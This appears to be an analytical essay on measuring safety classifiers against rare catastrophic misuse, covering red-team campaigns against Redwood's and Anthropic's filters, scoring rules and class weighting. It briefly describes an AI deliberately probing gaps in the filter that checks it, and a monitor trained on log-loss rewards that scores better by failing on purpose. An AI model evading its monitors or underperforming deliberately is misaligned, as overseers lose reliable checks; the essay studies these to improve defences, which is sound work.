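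On ordinary stories, filtering reduced the share of sentences with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, even before adversarial training. Each version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 examples, so this test could not show whether the extra training had helped. The time that contractors needed to find a failure showed a clear difference, as Ziegler and colleagues report (with 95% confidence intervals):

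| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

At a failure rate of 0.003%, about one in 33,000 accepted sentences describes an injury, yet a contractor with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes. The team let contractors write text that the story model would almost never produce, because a future AI system might deliberately look for gaps in the filter that checks its output.

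A few months later, Redwood Research judged the project much less favorably and concluded that the classifier was not robust to attack. One researcher had needed about 40 minutes to write a graphic death that the classifier scored at 0.10%, below its strict threshold. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline injuries, because the instructions rewarded low scores but not severe injuries. The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of those examples. If so, the doubled times are weak evidence of how long a different kind of attacker would need.

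### Counting failures in Anthropic's filters

Anthropic has published comparable measurements for filters that guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company pays *red teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a serious failure is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The failure counts below come from the paper, and the 95% intervals follow from them:

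| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals assume a Poisson distribution, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. For an observed count *n*, the interval includes every average for which the chance of *n* or more events and the chance of *n* or fewer are both at least 2.5%. For two failures, the interval runs from 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing both ends by 226,000 queries gives the range in the table.

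The failure counts alone don't establish the paper's conclusion that the whole-exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the older pair of classifiers. The older system received 75% of the queries, so if both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 failures would have had a 75% chance of occurring in the older one. In that case, the older system would have at least 13 of the failures about 25% of the time. Its true failure rate could be anywhere from half to 19 times that of the newer system.

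The same calculation gives 11% for 13 failures against the cascade's 5. The cascade and the whole-exchange classifier have almost identical rates, but with so few failures, one could easily be several times as robust as the other. The strongest comparison is between the older system and the three later ones together, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. A split at least this unfavorable to the older system would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time, which is some evidence that the later designs are better as a group. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a system fails half as often as the older one, a test would need about 2.5 million queries against each.

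These intervals understate the uncertainty because one tester may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, so failures aren't independent. For the last two systems in the table, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top bounty to $35,000. These changes probably made failures easier to find, so the newer systems may be better than their failure rates suggest. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered, which may have had the opposite effect.

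Discovery time is another measure, also based on a handful of cases. Testers found four attacks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one against the whole-exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the cascade. Experts outside the bounty program did find a way past the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

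### When the search stops

Those experts illustrate one objection to worst-case testing, which is that the result depends on who searches, for how long, and with what help. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration filter for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so a five-day test would have missed all four. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in more determined attackers.

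The hours spent attacking a classifier are hard to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours on attacks in an earlier private program, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and adjusts the estimate using the testers' own reports of their time. The most successful reports in that program mainly relied on weaknesses in the grading, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Operators need to know about such faults, but finding one doesn't show which classifier is better.

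A comparison is fair if each system gets the same kind of effort, even without a standard amount. Ziegler and colleagues assigned each contractor a random classifier every day, which should balance out differences in skill, and did not say which one it was. Anthropic's campaigns did not randomize assignments, and their testers could choose how much time to spend.

Replaying old attacks on a new filter is much easier to standardize than having people attack it directly, but it doesn't test whether they could find new attacks that work. Anthropic tried an improved filter on a sample of prompts from the private program. It did better than the filter the testers had attacked, and it refused about 1.74% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic instead of 44%, but nobody had designed an attack for it. Redwood's final classifier also did well on examples aimed at earlier versions, but contractors could still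 break it in under half an hour.

### The worst case under a cap

A worst-case score alone isn't enough to choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold never adds a miss, so a filter that blocks everything gets the best worst-case score. Because the prototype refused 44% of traffic, its good record against red teamers is hard to interpret.

Christiano's model avoids this by also counting reward. The aim is to get as much reward as the best policy that never causes a catastrophe, and a filter that blocks everything gets none. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a similar idea from Christiano, in which a model must always behave acceptably and also get a high average reward. For a filter, the natural equivalent is to fix the false-positive rate and maximize the lowest recall over the kinds of attack in *S*.

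The worst-case score is useless if *S* includes every conceivable exchange. In the four-kind example, an attacker who can perfectly imitate everyday traffic limits the operator's guaranteed recall to 0.1%, the same as flagging one exchange in 1,000 at random. There is some reason to exclude such perfect disguises from *S*, because disguising a request can make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the drop varied a lot, and a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

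If the attacker can use only the other three kinds, the operator has several reasonable options under the 0.1% cap:

| What the filter flags | Average recall | Lowest recall among the three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All explicit and disguised requests, 40% of ambiguous questions | 89% | 40% |
| 62.5% of each kind | 59% | 62.5% |
| All explicit requests, 60% of the other two kinds | 81% | 60% |

The second option has the best worst-case recall, but it lets through more than a third of the explicit requests. The third option's worst-case recall is 2.5 points lower and its average recall is about 22 points higher, which is a good trade unless every attacker knows the filter's weakest point.

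In practice, *S* is often a list of harms and attack types. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested classifiers on 11 categories of harmful question and also reported false-positive rates. The open-source tool LLM Guard raised no false alarms and scored 0.70 on the benchmark's overall measure, compared with 0.93 for the language model GPT-4. But LLM Guard missed every harmful question asked directly in nine of the 11 categories, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With about 30 questions per category, its true recall in any one of those nine could be as high as 10%, which is still far too low for a filter meant to stop catastrophes.

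## Whether asymmetric scoring keeps forecasters truthful and careful

A worst-case test includes only harmful exchanges, so a filter that blocks everything can pass it. Scoring only harmful exchanges can also distort probability estimates. If a company pays a contractor or trains a language model to estimate how likely each exchange is to be catastrophic, and bases the bonus or training reward on a score, the contractor or model will drift toward whatever reports score highest. An honest report should therefore score higher than a dishonest one, and a careful report should score enough higher than a careless one to justify the extra work.

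### Scoring only the disasters

After a disaster, people tend to judge forecasters by whether they saw it coming. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to introduce the general problem that always predicting catastrophe is a good strategy if evaluators look only at occasions when a catastrophe happened.

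In the simulation, three forecasters predicted a quantity that varied around a shifting average. The first knew the current average. The second knew only the quantity's long-run distribution. The third, the "extremist", knew the current average but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Mean error, all cases | Mean error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the current average | 0.64 | 1.35 |
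| Knows the long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. This reversal also occurs when the forecasters give full probability distributions and are scored with log loss. The reversal disappears when the quantity is highly predictable, but catastrophic misuse is unlikely to be that predictable.

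The effect is even stronger for a yes-or-no event. On harmful exchanges, log loss and the Brier score are both lowest when the forecaster reports a 100% probability of harm, so a contractor graded only on those exchanges gets the best score by reporting 100% for every exchange. A benchmark that reports only recall creates the same incentive, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

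The problem is milder if the harmless cases are kept but the loss on harmful ones is multiplied. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that a proper score stops being proper when its weight depends on the outcome, because the report with the best expected score is then the true distribution multiplied by the weight. The contractor would then inflate the odds of harm in every report, just as class weighting inflates the odds a classifier gives.

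Evaluators can safely select cases by their forecasts, because this does not use the outcome to choose the cases. For example, they can test calibration by checking how many of the exchanges scored above 1% turned out to be harmful.

Another response is to use a measure that gives bad scores to both always and never predicting an extreme event. Legrand, Naveau and Oesting (2021), in *Evaluation of binary classifiers for asymptotically dependent and independent extremes*, divide the number of errors by the number of cases that were either extreme or predicted to be. Never predicting an extreme event scores 1, the worst possible value, and always predicting one scores almost 1. In the worked example, however, filter A scores 0.999 and filter B 0.992, so both look nearly worthless. B also scores better whatever R is, although A is the better choice when R is above 6,000. The measure removes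 the incentive to raise false alarms indiscriminately, but it doesn't account for how many false alarms a catch is worth.

### Weighting by severity

A safety team may care much more about forecasts of mass casualties than about forecasts of petty fraud. It can give questions about mass casualties more weight and keep the score proper, as long as each question's weight doesn't depend on its answer.

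Let *P*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the severity of an exchange exceeds *z*, and let *o*(*z*) be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores for every severity level. Its threshold-weighted version gives each level a weight *v*(*z*):

score = ∫ *v*(*z*) (*P*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*.

Each Brier score in the integral is proper, and the weight *v*(*z*) doesn't depend on whether the severity reaches *z*, so the total is also proper. Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on levels in the top 5%. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster who knew the current average scored 0.018, the one who knew the long-run distribution scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

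In practice, a sum over a few levels can replace the integral. Suppose a team uses three levels, and a forecaster gives these probabilities for one exchange:

| Severity | Weight | Forecast | Loss if reached | Loss if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one person harmed | 1 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| At least 100 people harmed | 100 | 0.5% | 99 | 0.0025 |
| At least 10,000 people harmed | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,980 | 0.01 |

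If nobody is harmed, the total loss is 0.0129. Raising the last forecast to 10% would add about 100 to that loss, because the large weight applies to false alarms about mass casualties as well as to misses.

The severity threshold *z* sets how bad an outcome must be to count, while the cost threshold *c* sets how probable it must be before flagging is worthwhile. A large *v*(*z*) doesn't put extra weight on small probabilities, because the Brier score at each severity level still weights all cost thresholds evenly. In the table's last row, reporting one in a million when the true probability is 0.1% adds about 0.01 to the expected loss. Reporting 30% when the true probability is 60% adds 900, although an operator with a large R would flag the exchange either way.

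A team that cares about both dimensions has to weight both. Lerch and colleagues describe a version that replaces the Brier score at each severity level with log loss. The team could also use a range-only log loss at each level, with a higher range of R for worse outcomes.

Weighting scores toward the tail can also make it harder to tell which forecast is better. In simulations that compared a correct forecast with a slightly wrong one, tests based on ordinary log loss identified the correct one at least as reliably as tests based on tail-weighted scores. Lerch and colleagues explain this with the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The difference in log loss between two forecasts is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which is the best possible test statistic when one of them is exactly right. Safety teams usually compare classifiers that are all wrong somewhere, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that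 log loss is the best choice for them.

### Skill against a baseline

The term "asymmetric scoring rule" often refers to a family of rules that Winkler (1994) developed for a different purpose in *Evaluating Probabilities*. Winkler was concerned that ordinary scores mix a forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the task. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score is worst when the probability is one half and nearly perfect when the event is very rare, even if the forecaster knows only that it is rare. This makes it hard to compare rain forecasts for a desert with those for a coast.

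Winkler's rule measures the improvement over a baseline forecast, such as the base rate *b*. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, give the formulas for the version based on the Brier score. Higher scores are better:

score if harmful = ((1 − *b*)² − (1 − *p*)²)/*T*,

score if harmless = (*b*² − *p*²)/*T*,

where *T* is (1 − *b*)² if *p* is above *b*, and *b*² otherwise. The baseline forecast always scores 0, and a certain forecast that proves right scores 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* and reports it expects a score of (*q* − *b*)²/*T*, which grows with the distance from the baseline. For a baseline of one in a million, the scores are:

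| Report | Score if harmful | Score if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,999,999 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.02 | −0.0001 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

The large penalty for missed catastrophes in the first row comes entirely from the base rate. The scores would be identical whether a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 100,000. If catastrophes became twice as common, the penalty would halve, even though each one would be just as bad.

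Winkler's rule still weights some cost ratios more than others. Its threshold weight function is 2/*b*² below the baseline and 2/(1 − *b*)² above it. With a baseline of one in a million, 99.9999% of the weight falls on thresholds below one in a million, where the cost ratio R is about a million or more. Cost ratios between 1,000 and 100,000 get about a billionth of the weight. Iacopini and colleagues extend the rule to continuous quantities and use the baseline constant to express how strongly a policymaker dislikes errors in one direction. Changing the constant does shift the weight, but a safety team can't set it by plugging in R. The rule is therefore useful for testing whether a classifier improves on the base rate, but a poor choice for judging whether it suits a particular operator.

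### How little care is worth

A strictly proper rule guarantees that the true probability has the lowest expected loss, but the margin can be tiny. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in a million and the forecaster reports one in 100,000. The extra expected loss is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

under log loss, and (*p* − *q*)² ≈ 8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> under the Brier score. This tenfold error can matter a great deal. At R = 200,000, an operator would flag an exchange with the reported probability but not one with the true probability, and making the error on every exchange would shut down the service.

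Over a full day of 10 million exchanges, the error would add about 67 to a log loss that would otherwise be about 148. An evaluator could easily see that, but a contractor working on one exchange at a time has little reason to avoid the error. To make it cost the contractor an average of one cent per exchange, the company would have to charge about $1,500 per unit of log loss or $123 million per unit of Brier score. The contractor would then owe about $21,000 under log loss, or $123 million under the Brier score, for a catastrophe honestly scored at one in a million.

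In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the bounded rule that most rewards a forecaster for making an effort instead of repeating the base rate. Under the best rule, the forecaster reports only whether the probability is above or below the base rate *b*. Answering "above" scores 1 if the event happens and −*b*/(1 − *b*) if it does not, while answering "below" always scores 0. They call the rule V-shaped, after the graph of its expected reward.

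Suppose careful reading sorts exchanges into a suspicious one in 1,000, each with a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic, and a remainder with no chance at all. If the score can change the contractor's pay by at most $1,000 on any one exchange, careful reading earns the following on average:

| Rule | Extra pay per 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|
| V-shaped, centered on the base rate | $1.00 |
| Log loss, with reports below one in a million raised to that level | $0.43 |
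| Brier score | $0.001 |

Log loss gets fairly close to the best rule, while the Brier score offers practically no reward for care. Li and colleagues prove that the Brier score can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule when the designer knows the base rate. But if the designer doesn't know it, no rule can beat the Brier score's worst-case performance by more than a factor of 32.

Even under the best rule, a contractor earns only a dollar for reading 1,000 exchanges, so changing the formula won't make contractors careful at natural base rates. Planting test catastrophes would help much more. If one exchange in 100 were a planted catastrophe that careful reading always revealed, the V-shaped rule would pay an average of $10 per exchange. The contractor's honest probabilities would then reflect the higher rate of catastrophes, so the company would have to convert them back with the odds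 formula before using them on live traffic.

### Reports that earn nothing for accuracy

The V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, which means that an untruthful report never has a higher expected score than a truthful one but often has the same score. For example, a forecaster who thinks an exchange is riskier than average can report 100% without lowering their expected score.

A range-only log loss has the same weakness outside its range. When the range covers R from 1,000 to 100,000, reports of one in 200,000, one in a billion and zero all receive the same score. In the worked example, at least 90% of exchanges have a true probability of one in 100,000 or less. For these, further accuracy doesn't improve the forecaster's score once it is clear that the probability is below the range.

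An operator whose R stays in the range needs nothing more precise. The missing incentive becomes a problem if the company later sets R to a million, because the scores it has collected may not distinguish an exchange at one in 200,000 from one at one in a billion. Mixing in a little ordinary log loss restores strict propriety but adds only a little reward for accuracy. If log loss makes up 1% of the score, the expected penalty for the tenfold error is 6.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> wherever the range-only part is flat, compared with 6.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> under log loss alone.

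### Where a forecaster keeps working

A forecaster can usually choose how much to investigate. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models this choice with a biased coin. The expert starts out considering every bias equally likely and must predict tomorrow's flip. Today, they can flip the same coin as many times as they like, at a cost of *k* per flip. Weather forecasting is similar, since meteorologists run many simulations and each one uses computing time.

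After *n* flips of a coin whose true probability of heads is *x*, one more flip raises the expected score by about *x*(1 − *x*)*w*(*x*)/(2*n*²), where *w* is the threshold weight function. The expert stops when this gain falls below *k*, so the number of flips is roughly

*n* = √(*x*(1 − *x*)*w*(*x*)/(2*k*)).

A larger weight at a given probability therefore makes a forecaster work harder there. The Brier score has a constant *w*, so an expert makes only 1/500 as many flips when the true probability is one in a million as when it is one half. Log loss has *w*(*x*) = 1/(*x*(1 − *x*)), which cancels the other factors, so the number of flips is the same for every coin. A harsher rule, with a loss of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) when the event happens, leads to about 22 times as many flips at one in a million as at one half. These figures apply when flips take very little effort, because an expert needs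 well over a million flips before the estimate for a one-in-a-million coin stabilizes.

Neyman and colleagues also found the rule that gives the smallest average error for the same expected payment to a perfectly informed expert. The harsher rule's average error is about 1% above that minimum, log loss's about 3% and the Brier score's about 10%. These small differences shouldn't reassure a safety team, because they are averaged over coins of every bias, and only 0.1% of those coins have a probability of heads below 0.1%. The average also uses absolute errors, so confusing one in a million with one in 100,000 barely changes it.

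The best scoring rule depends on which errors matter. In the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman explains that as large errors count for more relative to small ones, the best familiar rule shifts from the harsher rule to log loss and then to the Brier score. Predicting 0.1% instead of 0.2% is a small error on this scale, but errors like this change decisions about rare catastrophes. This favors rules that penalize forecasters severely when an event they gave a tiny probability occurs.

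### Language models rewarded by a score

Developers now use these rules to train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will make them overconfident. For a monitor of rare catastrophes, this reward has the same defect as accuracy, since always answering "harmless" would earn almost the full reward.

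*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to give probabilities for real events, using the negative Brier score as the reward. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a model of this size trained with a proper score matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

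Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper rules as rewards for the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered yes-or-no questions about news events, about 27% of which had happened. For each question it wrote eight answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. These are the results on 965 new questions:

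| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUROC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 4.3% | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 5.7% | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 5.4% | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 4.5% | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 9.5% | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 11.0% | 0.725 | 663 |

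All five rewards improved the forecasts. The log-trained model was the best calibrated, and its answers had the least random variation, which is valuable when a filter acts on a single answer. The Brier-trained model was best at ranking. The Beta(8, 8) model, whose reward concentrates on probabilities near one half, wrote the most and improved the least, so longer reasoning did not bring better forecasts. Most of the differences between rewards are small, and the main comparison trained each model only once, so some of them may be due to chance.

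The Beta(2, 8) reward is asymmetric and emphasizes low probabilities of around 10% to 20%. Only 0.004% of its weight lies below 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for the Brier score. A safety team that chose it for its asymmetry would put less emphasis on rare catastrophes than if it had used the Brier score.

The training method would also fail at natural base rates. Turtel and colleagues ran 200 steps with 32 questions each, 6,400 in total. If each question were an exchange drawn at random from traffic with one catastrophe per million, the chance of including even one would be about 0.6%. Without one, the lowest reported probability in each group would always score best or tie for best, and the model would learn to give every exchange the lowest probability it could. Training needs many more harmful examples than live traffic supplies, whichever proper scoring rule provides the reward.

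Reinforcement learning may not be necessary either. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the right label is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the noise from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the only feedback is the result of the action the system took, or when the model reasons in text before stating a probability. The survey adds that a separate calibrator has outperformed models fine-tuned for forecasting, and calls for comparisons with equal data and computing. Without such comparisons, developers may credit the reward with fixing a distortion that a simple correction after training could have removed.

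### How harshly to punish a confident miss

Log loss has no upper limit, so forecasters keep some incentive to be accurate at even the smallest probabilities. The lack of a limit can cause problems, though, when a forecaster also controls what it is forecasting.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to give an answer and their confidence in it, and adds a proper score for the confidence to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a monitor must name the type of harm in an exchange, and its best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With log loss, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, has a reward of 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose. With the Brier score, an honest answer with probability *q* of being right has an expected reward of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This is never below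 0, so failing on purpose never earns a higher reward. The objection to log loss does not apply to a monitor that only estimates the probability of harm, because it has no answer to get wrong on purpose.

Proper rules may not keep human forecasters truthful, because they assume that the forecaster wants the highest average payment. According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), this requires the forecaster to be indifferent to risk and to value the payment equally whatever happens. A contractor facing a small chance of a $21,000 penalty probably meets neither condition. If the contractor is paid in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize, indifference to risk is no longer needed. The score must then be bounded, because a chance of winning can't go below zero. Lottery tickets don't help if the value of the payment depends on what happens, and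 a contractor who expects to be blamed for a missed catastrophe still has a reason to exaggerate its probability.

Every proper rule rewards forecasters for predicting the label, even when the label is wrong. If reviewers mislabel one harmless exchange in 100,000 as catastrophic, the worked example has about 100 false catastrophes a day alongside the 10 real ones. The average report that scores best is then about 11 in a million, although the true rate is 1 in a million. A single wrong label can distort log loss more than the Brier score. If a forecaster gives a mislabeled exchange a probability of one in a billion, the log loss is 20.7, while the Brier score is at most 1.

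Developers usually limit the log loss by clipping the reported probabilities. Turtel and colleagues raised any report below 0.1% to 0.1%, which kept the loss below about 6.9. That floor was reasonable for news events, but it would be useless for an operator with R above 999, whose cost threshold is below 0.1%. Training would not reward the model for distinguishing an exchange with a 0.05% risk from one with a one-in-a-million risk. Lowering the floor to one in ten million would raise the largest possible loss only to 16.1 and would keep the reward for accuracy at every cost threshold down to the new floor.

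## Whether weighting the training loss yields a better detector

Teams with few harmful examples usually consider giving them extra weight in training, which inflates the predicted odds of harm. On the threshold view, weighting gains nothing once the developer corrects those odds, while on the tailored-loss view it helps a limited model by moving its errors away from the thresholds the operator uses. A fair test therefore has to compare detectors after correction or at the same false-positive rate.

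### What is left after the correction

Call the class weight *k* here, to keep it apart from the threshold weight function *w*(*c*). If the true probability of harm is *q*, the best output under weighted log loss is *kq*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*). Putting that output back into the loss shows what the developer is really minimizing, as a function of the corrected probability:

loss if harmful = −*k* log[*kq*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)],

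loss if harmless = −log[(1 − *q*)/(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)].

The slope of the harmless loss is *k*/((1 − *q*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)). For any proper scoring rule that slope equals *q* times the threshold weight function, so

*w*(*c*) = *k*/(*c*(1 − *c*)(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)).

With *k* = 1 this is ordinary log loss. With any other *k*, weighted training followed by correction amounts to training with a different, asymmetric proper loss. At the threshold for cost ratio R, it multiplies log loss's weight by *k*(R + 1)/(R + *k*):

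| Cost ratio R | *k* = 99 | *k* = 10,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 9,100 | 91,000 |

Thresholds well below 1/*k* get the full factor of *k*, and higher thresholds get less. A weight of 99 has almost the same effect at R = 1,000 as at R = 100,000, so it only reduces the relative emphasis on thresholds above about 1%. This is cruder than the tailoring Buja and colleagues had in mind, in which the weight peaks around the operator's own threshold.

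Even so, the shift can be large. At R = 1,000, scoring an exchange at 30% when the truth is 60% is harmless, while scoring one at 0.05% when the truth is 0.2% is damaging. Yet unweighted log loss penalizes the harmless error about 150 times as heavily. With *k* = 1,000, the harmless error adds 0.50 to the expected loss and the damaging one adds 0.69, so training now favors fixing the damaging error when the model can't avoid both.

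### A balanced training set already carries a weight

Changing the mix of examples has the same effect on the expected loss as a class weight, but discarding harmless examples loses information, and repeating harmful ones takes more compute.

The total *k* is the odds of harm in the training set divided by the odds in live traffic, times any explicit weight. At a base rate of one in a million, a balanced training set has a *k* of about a million before any explicit weighting. The last column of the table then applies, with 91 times as much added emphasis at R = 100,000 as at R = 1,000. When *k* is far above every plausible R, the weight function approaches 1/(*c*²(1 − *c*)), which is the function for an operator who averages over R on a log scale and measures the severity of errors in units of one false alarm.

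An operator with R = 10,000 who wanted *k* to match would need 100 harmless examples for each harmful one, or a weight of 0.01 on the harmful half of a balanced set. Adding a weight of 99 to the harmful half would shift the emphasis in the wrong direction, toward cost ratios of around 100 million. For rare catastrophes, the developer chooses a weight when choosing how many harmless examples to collect, so "unweighted training" can refer to different policies.

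### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues dispute the assumption behind tailored losses that a model learns best what its loss emphasizes. They argue that a loss gives a classifier two incentives, one for how to *choose* an output given what it has learned and one for how much to *learn* from the data. Class weighting gets the choice right, since it leads the model to err on the side of diagnosing pneumonia, but it can weaken the incentive to learn.

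Suppose a model can tell only that each X-ray in a group has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. It might then learn to split the group into a half with a 40% chance and a half with a 60% chance. If the loss gives pneumonia cases a weight of 99, the best outputs for the two halves are 98.5% and 99.3%. The model would already output about 99% for the whole group, so learning the split barely lowers its loss.

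The weight function measures this exactly. If learning splits a group at probability *q* into two equal halves at *q* + *d* and *q* − *d*, the expected loss falls by about *w*(*q*)*d*²/2 when *d* is small. Autor and colleagues scale the two class weights to add up to one, so that weighted training uses 0.99 and 0.01 where unweighted training uses 0.5 and 0.5. On that scale, weighting multiplies the reward for learning at probability *c* by 1.98/(1 + 98*c*):

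| Probability | Reward for learning, relative to unweighted training |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 1.80 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

The flattening covers nearly the whole range of probabilities. Multiplying both weights by a constant doesn't fix it, because developers would offset the larger loss with a smaller learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model.

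The top rows matter for rare catastrophes. Autor and colleagues say that weighting raises the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities and could conceivably be the better choice where early learning is very easy. They measure the incentive by the slope of the loss, which is steeper under weighting only below about one in 10,000. Curvature is a better guide, because when a model splits a group in two, the halves' probabilities average to the original and a constant slope cancels out. Measured by curvature, weighting with *k* = 99 increases the reward for splitting a group when the probability is below 1%, which is exactly the cost threshold for R = 99. The thresholds for cost ratios from 1,000 to 100,000 are lower, so on data with the natural mix, weighting increases the reward at those thresholds too. But it at most doubles the reward there, and it cuts the reward at middling probabilities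 by a much larger factor.

That result depends on the training set having the natural mix of harmful and harmless examples. On a balanced training set, the cutoffs for R = 1,000 and R = 100,000 rise to 99.9% and 91%. At those cutoffs, extra weight on the harmful class reduces the reward for learning.

### X-rays, cats and maple trees

Autor and colleagues tested their argument on two kinds of image. They trained a 121-layer network for 40 passes through 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, either one of 14 conditions or "no finding". They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR, two standard collections of small photographs. For CIFAR, they put the weight on the hardest class, which was cats in the 10-class collection and maple trees in the 100-class one.

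In each setting they trained five networks with a 99-to-1 weight and five without, and then applied the odds correction to the unweighted networks' outputs. One further setting weighted every X-ray label by its rarity. They judged both groups by the *weighted* loss, the one that only the first group had trained on. They also scaled the weights so that a model that simply output the class shares would start at the same loss either way. These are the averages:

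| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, unweighted then corrected | Reduction in loss | Gain in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| All X-ray labels, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
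| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

The last column compares the weighted value of correct classifications, which is what a hospital would care about. The unweighted networks had lower loss in every setting. In every setting except infiltration, the worst of the five corrected networks beat the best of the five weighted ones, which would happen by chance about once in 252 tries. For flexible, pretrained networks, this is strong evidence against the idea that a model does best on the loss it trained on.

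This result counts less against weighting in practice. The 27% reduction for cats was in an already tiny loss, and it barely improved the classifier's decisions. For pneumonia, the decisions improved more, but the evidence is weaker. Pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images, so a test set with the same share would contain about 55 cases, each counting as much as 99 other images. Autor and colleagues also reported each run's best result across all its checks against the test set. This makes both methods look better than they are, although for pneumonia the same method was ahead after every pass through the training data.

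All of these tests had many classes, whereas a filter makes a yes-or-no judgment. In earlier work on detecting pneumonia, a yes-or-no task, three of the same four economists found an effect in the same direction that was statistically significant but small in practical terms. They suspect that the harm from weighting grows with the complexity of the problem.

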